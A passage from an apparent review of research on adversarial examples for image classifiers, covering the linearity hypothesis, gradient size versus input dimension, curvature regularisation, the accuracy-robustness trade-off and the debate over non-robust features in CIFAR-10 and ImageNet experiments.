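In the CIFAR-10 example, the right-hand side is 96$m$. Suppose that an average image lies on the decision boundary and that colour values vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.25. The contributions of these variations to the score largely cancel, giving a typical score of about 14$m$, so the attack succeeds easily. If every colour value instead differs from its average by 0.25 in the direction of its weight, the score is 768$m$ and the attack fails. Both cases have the same number of dimensions, but the attack succeeds in the first because it lines up with the weights much better than the image does.

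The same condition explains Tanay and Griffin's images with a black or white right half. The classifier weights all 5,000 pixels on the right equally, and each image differs from the boundary by 0.5 at each one. The image and the weights are perfectly aligned, so an attacker needs ε = 0.5, which turns the whole half grey.

Tanay and Griffin find the changes to MNIST digits too visible, and note that the linear weights look like the average three minus the average seven, so people can interpret the perturbation. This weakens MNIST as evidence, but linear classifiers can also fail under changes that do not affect the true label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies artificial data with a known true rule and separately counts the attacks that leave the true label unchanged. As the number of parameters grew relative to the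 data, these attacks caused more error, although total error under them fell because the model made fewer ordinary mistakes. A small ReLU network showed the same pattern.

### Gradient size and input dimension

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) makes a second correction. Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate of linear growth assumes that the average weight stays the same size as inputs are added. In practice, engineers start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, to keep its output in a steady range. With $d$ inputs, a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the largest change in the output is $\varepsilon \times d \times 1/\sqrt d = \varepsilon\sqrt d$.

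This also partly answers Tanay and Griffin's objection, because the typical output no longer grows with $d$, while the effect of an attack does grow, though only as $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds for a broad class of ReLU networks with random starting weights, almost regardless of their design. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, or any network after training.

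For trained networks, they rely on experiments. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained a convolutional network at each size with the same number of parameters. Accuracy did not depend on image size. But the sum of the absolute gradient values grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so it was about eight times as large at 256 pixels per side as at 32. Vulnerability rose along with this sum.

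Copying pixels adds no information, so this increase must come from the classifier. A linear classifier could avoid it by dividing each original weight equally among the copies, which would leave the scores, the sum of absolute weights and the ℓ∞ budget an attacker needs unchanged. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers seem to have learned something close to this solution, while the convolutional networks did not. Strong enough adversarial training removed most of the effect of image size, and accuracy fell little until the effect had almost disappeared.

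Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem more likely lies in the classifiers than in the images. They contrast this with explanations based on concentration of measure, which concern how probability is spread in high-dimensional spaces. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds, across image datasets and network designs, that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in vulnerability, but leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

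The evidence on gradient size is stronger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways, including adversarial training and direct penalties on the gradient. A network's average gradient size almost entirely predicted its vulnerability, whichever training method was used. Penalising the gradient also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training. However, a linear approximation is most accurate for tiny changes, and the attacks in this experiment changed pixels by only 0.5% of their range, about a sixth of the usual limit. Those on enlarged images changed pixels by only 0.08%.

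### Robust networks are more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes networks more linear, whereas it should make them less linear if excessive linearity is why they fail. They trained ordinary image networks for a few more rounds on adversarial examples and measured the curvature of the loss around test images, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. The extra training sharply reduced the curvature and made the decision boundaries flatter.

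They then reduced curvature by training with a penalty on changes in the gradient instead of with adversarial examples. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0% to 36.3%, against 43.7% with adversarial training. Standard accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. This is a better test than a correlation because the training penalty acts on the suspected cause.

They show mathematically how curvature can help an attacker. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the classifier errs, and its slope in the steepest direction starts at 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker must move a distance of 1. If the slope instead increases by 4 for each unit of distance, a distance of 0.5 is enough, since 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 1.

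Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, reached a similar result with another measure. They define γ as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its linear approximation. It follows that

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \le |\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma.$$

An attack can raise the loss greatly only if the gradient is large or the loss is far from linear. A network trained with penalties on both reached 52.81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tested, against 49.79% for a comparable adversarially trained network.

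Qin and colleagues also found that penalising γ alone was enough to give robustness. This may be because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is never negative. A classifier that is confidently right about an image has a loss near zero. If the loss is also nearly linear around the image, it cannot rise steeply in any direction, because it would then fall below zero in the opposite direction. Since $L(x-\delta)\ge 0$, it follows that $\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\le L(x)+\gamma$, so the loss under attack is at most $2L(x)+2\gamma$. For example, if $L(x)$ and γ are both 0.1, no attack can raise the loss above 0.4, and the classifier can be wrong only if the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69.

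Penalizing non-linearity thus also penalizes the gradient. The experiments show that making the loss more linear improves robustness, but they do not show that it would if the gradient stayed the same size.

A linear score also doesn't imply a linear loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues' derivation is about the score. If an attack on a two-class linear classifier lowers the correct class's score $s$ from 5 to −5, the score changes linearly, but the loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, rises from 0.007 to about 5. Extrapolating from the loss's initial slope would give only 0.07. Ordinary networks could therefore have highly curved losses even if their scores were nearly linear.

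In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) avoided this difficulty by examining the network function itself. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and their method finds every linear piece along a straight line between two images. They applied it to lines between test images and FGSM versions that changed the network's answer. If the network were linear over that distance, each line would stay within one piece, but the lines crossed many. In one set of results, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction of the same length.

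Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so the researchers also compared the gradients along each line with the gradient at the original image. The average difference was more than 250%. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance.

These results refute the claim that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. But Goodfellow and colleagues' account of transfer requires only that the attack direction keep a positive dot product with the gradient, which can happen even when the gradient changes a great deal.

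### Linear enough to attack, or vulnerable because linear

The success of FGSM shows that networks are linear enough for one gradient to point towards an error, but not that linearity causes the error or that one gradient is enough to find most of the errors nearby. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, an ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 4/255. A 20-step attack that recalculated the gradient at each step reduced this to 0.2%. The network further trained on adversarial examples kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under the 20-step attack. One step therefore did almost as well as twenty against this network, which was both more linear and far more robust.

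Non-linearity can also hide errors without removing them. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training with attacks of only one or two steps made the loss extremely non-linear, with γ around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. Networks trained against weak attacks can learn a loss surface so irregular that weak attacks fail while stronger ones still succeed. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore a poor measure of linearity when it is low and of robustness when it is high.

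Researchers still sometimes use FGSM to measure linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) concerns images altered so that networks trained on them learn little of use. Citing Goodfellow and colleagues, it treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of more linear behaviour. This assumes the linearity hypothesis instead of testing it, and the adversarially trained networks contradict the assumption, since they are more linear but lose less accuracy.

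The best-supported part of the linear account is that small effects across many inputs add up when an attacker aligns them, and that networks with larger gradients are easier to attack. The evidence doesn't support making networks less linear as a remedy. As Tanay and Griffin point out, the sum of these effects also doesn't predict which datasets will produce vulnerable classifiers. That depends on why training gives weight to so many patterns that a small change can reverse.

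## Predictive features that small changes can reverse

Training for accuracy gives weight to any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that a small change can reverse. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which every highly accurate classifier has to rely on such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues from experiments that photographs contain them too and that ordinary networks use them. On this view, an adversarial example exploits a real regularity in the data that people don't notice.

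### Many weak inputs

The task of Tsipras and colleagues has two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One input is strongly but imperfectly predictive, and $d$ others are weakly predictive:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.95 and there are 900 weak inputs, each with mean $0.1y$ and variance 1. The sign of a single weak input matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 also has mean $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or 1/30. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong input.

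An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 can shift every weak input by 0.2 against the label. This moves the mean of their average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, so the average has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time. Each shift is a fifth of the input's ordinary random variation. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of $x_1$ within the same limit, because that would take a change of more than 1.

The attack works by adding up small effects, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account. The model adds a reason for a classifier to give weight to all those inputs: each carries a little information about the label. It also suggests why attacks transfer, since classifiers trained on separate samples all learn to use the weak inputs.

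### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the problem by combining the inputs more cleverly. If the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is at least 99% accurate on unmodified inputs has at most 19% robust accuracy.

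A count over 1,000 examples shows why. In about 50 of them, the strong input has the wrong sign and the weak inputs point to the right answer. A 99% accurate classifier makes at most 10 mistakes, so it follows the strong input in at most 10 of those 50 cases, or one in five. In the other 950 examples, the attacker shifts the weak inputs to point to the wrong answer. These examples then have the same pattern of inputs as the 50, except that the strong input is right. Because the classifier has no way to separate the two groups, it still follows the strong input at most one time in five and gets at most 190 examples right. In the original 50, the attack leaves every input pointing to the wrong answer, and these examples do not raise the limit of 190.

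A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, but ordinary training does not find it. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak inputs are slightly more predictive ($\eta\ge 4/\sqrt d$), a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both. More data would not change this, because the conflict between standard and robust accuracy is in the distribution itself.

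The same pattern appears in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. Restricting ordinary training to the better-correlated pixels made the classifier robust without adversarial training, and adding more pixels raised standard accuracy but reduced robustness. This is good evidence because the experiment changes the suspected cause directly, although only in a linear model of simple images.

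Deep networks show a similar pattern, but the cause is less clear. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller adversarial perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third of that needed for a model with 60% accuracy. The models also differ in many other ways, so accuracy may not be the cause.

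The trade-off also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. They suggest that with little data the attacked images act as useful extra examples. This may partly explain why Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training slightly reduced the error on unmodified digits. Even where robust models are less accurate on average, they can do better on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test images on which they beat standard models.

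### Whether the attack changes the right answer

The main objection to the artificial task is that the attack changes what the label should be. After a shift of 0.2, the weak inputs have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. If their average is now $-0.1$ for an example whose label was $+1$, they give odds of about 66 million to one for $-1$. The strong input, if correct, gives odds of only 19 to one for $+1$. Someone who knew the whole data model but not about the attack should therefore answer $-1$.

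One defence of the task is that editing the inputs does not change the label, just as changing a proxy in causal Goodhart does not change the goal. But then the classifier fails only because someone has replaced the evidence for the correct answer with evidence for the other one, which is less puzzling than mistaking a photograph of a dog for an ostrich.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, turn this into a general argument about how to define robustness. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error rate on a given distribution. They propose requiring a classifier to keep its answer constant around an input only as far as the Bayes classifier does. By that standard, the most accurate classifier is also robust. They developed the argument further in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

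They also show that a fixed budget does little harm when few inputs lie within that distance of the Bayes classifier's decision boundary. If 1% do, the most robust classifier loses at most one percentage point of standard accuracy. In the example with 900 weak inputs, 99.9% of inputs lie within 0.2 of the boundary where the weak inputs' average changes sign, so this bound is too loose to be useful. For some distributions, a budget that is only slightly too large makes the most accurate and the most robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

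*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also links the loss of accuracy to a definition of robustness that requires the same answer for every input within the perturbation budget, rather than the correct answer for each one.

The objection is weaker for photographs. People decide what a photograph shows, and they do not see the change, even if it adds a faint pattern that is excellent evidence for "cat" among natural images. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier for their task is both robust and more than 99% accurate, whereas researchers commonly assume that people achieve both on standard image sets. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle cues that people ignore.

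Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that good robust classifiers exist, since people seem to recognise images robustly. He shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise because the available classifiers are too simple. In one of his tasks, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, each input is $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change each input by 0.5. With 40,000 inputs, their sum is typically 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always correct. The attacker can move the sum by 20,000, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. Rounding every input to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ before adding undoes the attack, but linear classifiers cannot do this rounding, and none of them is robust on this task.

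The attack in this task does not destroy the evidence for the true label, so the objection to Tsipras and colleagues' task does not apply. In another of Nakkiran's tasks, one faint input reveals the label, and computing the label from the other inputs takes exponential time. A classifier can be accurate by reading the faint input, but it has to do the computation to be robust.

Recent theory supports the idea that richer classifiers lose less accuracy when made robust. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) places no limit on a classifier's complexity and bounds how far adversarial training can move its decision boundary from the Bayes classifier's. The distance is at most proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. How much this shift affects standard accuracy depends on how many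 inputs lie near the boundary.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues generalise the strong and weak inputs to features of any kind. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1 over the data. With two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, they define:

- A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label on ordinary data: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[y\cdot f(x)]\ge\rho$.
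- A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to each input: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma$.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$.

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, so whether a feature is robust depends on the budget as well as on the data.

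In the example with 900 weak inputs, the strong input has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A change of 0.2 reduces this to 0.7, so the strong input is a robust feature. The average of the weak inputs, scaled to variance 1, is more useful, at 0.95, but it is non-robust because the attack turns its usefulness into −0.95.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and uses the sign as its prediction. Ordinary training weights features only by how useful they are for prediction, so it does not favor robust ones. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds that in its own models the accuracy-robustness trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features.

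### Training on a robust network's features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep. They built a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image $x$, they recorded the activations $g(x)$ in the network's last layer before the class scores. They treat these activations as the features the network uses.
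3. They started from a different training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to bring its activations as close as possible to $g(x)$.
4. They gave the resulting image the label of $x$.

Patterns left over from the starting image should not help predict the new label, because the starting image was chosen independently of that label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the unmodified test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

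| Training method | Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary | Robustified | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary | Control | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images, without attacks, therefore gave a fairly robust network. Starting each image from random noise instead of another photograph gave similar results, with 29.40% robust accuracy at 0.5. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights.

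The experiment holds the training method fixed and changes the data, so it is much more informative than a comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. It rules out explanations in which a component of ordinary training, such as a particular architecture or optimiser, causes the failure whatever the data. It is weaker evidence about which features made the difference, because Ilyas and colleagues could match the features the robust network used but could not check that all the others had become useless.

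The new network was also much less robust than an adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on unseen robustified images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. So part of the loss comes from failure to generalise and part from the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

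Their best-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to recognise ordinary images. If adversarial perturbations only exploit flaws in one network, another network should learn nothing from them about real cats and dogs. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the perturbations were meant to be the only useful guide to the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50.
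2. For each training image, they picked a target class.
3. They perturbed the image until the network assigned it to the target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. This is less than a third of the distance that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.
4. They relabelled the image with the target class.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes two versions of a training set made of nearly unchanged photographs whose labels look wrong to a person. In one version, the target class that became each image's label was chosen at random. In the other, it was the class after the original in the list, so all cats became "deer" and all deer became "dog". New networks were trained on each set in the ordinary way and tested on unmodified images with correct labels. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones,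 such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The networks therefore learned to recognise real cats from a training set in which images that looked like cats to a person were not reliably labelled "cat". The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, the scores depend heavily on how well a network recognises dogs.

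The deterministic version has lower accuracy but is the stronger test, because random targets can leave robust features correlated with the new labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, whose feature value rises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose value rises to −0.9. The average is therefore 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and, by the same reasoning, −0.1 for images labelled "dog". This slight correlation has the same direction as in real images, and a network could learn from it.

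With deterministic targets in this two-class example, every image labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, and every image labelled "dog" is a cat with a value of 0.9. A network that relied on the feature would label real cats as dogs. Robust features can therefore only lower accuracy on the real test set, so any success must come from something else in the perturbations.

On unmodified test images, the CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues trained with deterministic targets gave the true class 43.7% of the time. It gave the next class in the list, which it would have learned from the visible objects in its training images, only 16.2% of the time. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Those perturbations lacked strong non-robust features, so the new network mostly learned the wrong labels paired with the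 visible objects.

This control helps address a problem that Goh (2019) raises in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Under the definitions, the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one counts as a useful, non-robust feature, because the robust part makes it useful and the fragile part makes it non-robust. If networks relied only on such mixtures, an attack would flip only the useless part, the robust part would still go with the original class, and training with deterministic targets would teach the wrong labels. The 43.7% accuracy suggests that the fragile patterns are useful in themselves.

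The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare, meaningless pockets. Unlike the accounts based on Goodhart's law and linearity, the non-robust account has direct evidence that adversarial perturbations carry information about unmodified images. Later work, including *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), has retested these datasets, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical data. Another interpretation of the relabelling experiment is based on the geometry of decision boundaries.

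### Transfer between architectures

If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should reverse them in the others too. This would also explain why networks often agree on the wrong answer, since the perturbation contains a cue that really predicts the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the deterministic set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images, which indicates how well that architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then trained each architecture on normal data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the deterministic set. The same was true when they counted an attack as successful only if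 the network gave the intended wrong class.

The correlation covers only five architectures and does not establish what they share. It is consistent with Nakkiran's (2019) finding, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, that a network could not learn to classify ordinary images from adversarial examples constructed not to transfer.

### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also study a model in which non-robust features arise from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix:

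$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\Sigma_*).$$

With enough data, standard training by maximum likelihood recovers the true mean and covariance, and the classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*$. The corresponding measure of a change $\delta$ is therefore the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\delta}$, which scales the change by the natural variation in its direction. The attacker's budget instead limits the ordinary length $\|\delta\|_2$. In directions where the data vary very little, a change can fit within this budget and still have a very large Mahalanobis distance.

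Suppose the first of two inputs has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1. The classifier's score is then $x_1+20x_2$. It is correct 98.7% of the time, but an attacker has to move an average example only 0.25 to reach the decision boundary, although the two class means are 2.04 apart.

Robust training keeps the mean but replaces the covariance with

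$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the attacker's budget grows. The formula holds for small budgets in a slightly relaxed version of the problem. It adds artificial variance in every direction, which matters most where the data have little of their own. With $\lambda=4$, the two variances in the example rise from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.46 and 0.31, and the score becomes roughly $0.69x_1+0.66x_2$. The second input loses nearly all its extra weight. An average example is now 0.86 from the boundary instead of 0.25, but standard accuracy drops to 88.2%.

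The model may also explain why robust networks have more readable gradients. In the example, the direction that changes the score fastest is 76° from the line between the two class means after standard training and 32° after robust training. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training improves this alignment in the worst case over possible means. Tsipras and colleagues had observed something similar in image networks, where adversarial training produced gradients that followed edges and other visible structure. They also perturbed photographs far beyond the limits used in training (15 times the limit for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2). The results often looked like members of another class for robust networks, but not for ordinary ones.

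Another theorem gives the increase in loss that an attacker can cause after standard training in $d$ dimensions. If the attacker pays a penalty of strength $C$ for longer perturbations, the increase is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d.$$

For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, which makes the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With $C=2$ and two inputs of variance 1, the increase is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, it is about 36.

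This theorem has limited relevance to misclassification. Its loss measures how well a normal distribution fits the attacked data, and the attacker raises it by pushing each example further from the mean of its own class, which does not necessarily move the example towards the other class. The example with two inputs, where the attacker aims for the decision boundary, is closer to the misclassification that needs explaining.

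### What Ilyas and colleagues do not claim

The abstract of the 2019 paper attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. In their published replies, Engstrom and colleagues, the same team, claim more cautiously that adversarial vulnerability can arise from features that help to classify ordinary inputs. They accept that it can also arise from what they call bugs, such as overfitting to a limited training set, and they do not estimate how much each contributes. They argue that removing such bugs would not be enough to prevent it, because a network trained only for accuracy could still rely on useful non-robust features.

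They also do not claim that every such feature forces a choice between accuracy and robustness. The 2019 paper includes a task in which a non-robust feature is predictive but unnecessary. Standard training learns an accurate but non-robust classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

They also deny that the dataset alone is responsible. A network may not learn useful non-robust features even if the data contain them, and Engstrom and colleagues allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features that cause adversarial examples.

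## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the network

When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's target class, the networks learned to recognise ordinary photographs. This result could support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some adversarial perturbations carry information about labels. A stronger claim is that this information reflects a real pattern in photographs, which predicts the label whether or not a particular network uses it. The strongest is that every adversarial example relies on such a pattern.

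In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies from Engstrom and colleagues. Three of the comments report experiments that help distinguish between these claims.

### Robust cues in the relabelled images

Random target classes can let robust cues leak into the relabelled images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each class, and confirmed mathematically that they resist ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only these features, and tested it on ordinary images.

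The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the set with random targets, where guessing gives 10%, so robust cues explain part of that result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches Ilyas and colleagues' figure for restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so robust cues account for a larger part of the total than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound on the accuracy robust cues can provide, because ten linear features miss much of what a robust deep network could use.

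On the set with deterministic targets, accuracy was 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage is an unlikely explanation of the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for this set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses random targets. Its networks reached 59.24% on a set of pathology images where guessing gives 11%, but some of that accuracy may come from leakage.

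### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not necessary. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier classified photographs of clothes as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly.

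Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. On this reading, the relabelled adversarial examples reveal the first network's decision boundary, and the second network copies it.

A network trained only on wrongly labelled adversarial examples can classify many of the original points correctly even when the original data has no real pattern. Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points in a square and trained a network to fit them all. He then trained a second network only on adversarial examples for the first, with their wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Because the original labels were random, it could only have learned them from what the first network had memorised.

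Engstrom and colleagues reply that their experiment works across different architectures, so the second network must be copying features, as they had claimed, rather than weights. They suggest that a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A network trained on that mistake would learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true of real photographs.

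This reply is convincing for CIFAR-10 but not for the 32 points, because the two experiments use different tests. Wallace tested the second network on the points the first had memorised, so copying the first network's boundary was enough. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs neither network had seen, where a copied boundary helps only if it follows a pattern that holds for new images. Distillation explains how the information gets into the relabelled set, but not why it helps classify new photographs correctly.

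### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, which may point partly towards real cues for that class. For example, an attack that turns "dog" into "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran designed an attack to avoid such cues. Besides the network $f$ under attack, he trained ten others of the same design, $f_i$, from different random starting weights. For an image with true class $y$ and target class $t$, the attack minimises

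$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

The attack therefore searches for a change that fools $f$ while the other ten classifiers still give the right answer. Nakkiran compared it with an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2. He measured how often each attack transferred to a newly trained network, and used each to build a relabelled training set with deterministic targets.

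| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples | Next class given instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column shows how often the new network gave the class after the true one, as it would if it had learned from the visible objects. When trained on the non-transferring examples, it learned almost entirely from those objects. This refutes the claim that all adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data. The exceptions are not rare, since Nakkiran found one for nearly every image. His result also counts against a simple version of the distillation account. The labels on these examples match the first network's answers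 too, but training on them does not reproduce that network's boundary.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that these examples are "bugs" but reply that the experiment strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, since the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which networks learned nothing. But the table weakens another of their arguments, that networks trained on the deterministic set prefer the non-robust cues to the visible objects. In Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ∞ set, networks preferred the visible objects, at 40.4% against 23.7%, so the preference depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

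Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile pattern in the data. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and all black or all white, with a little pixel noise. Ten percent of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and it failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01.

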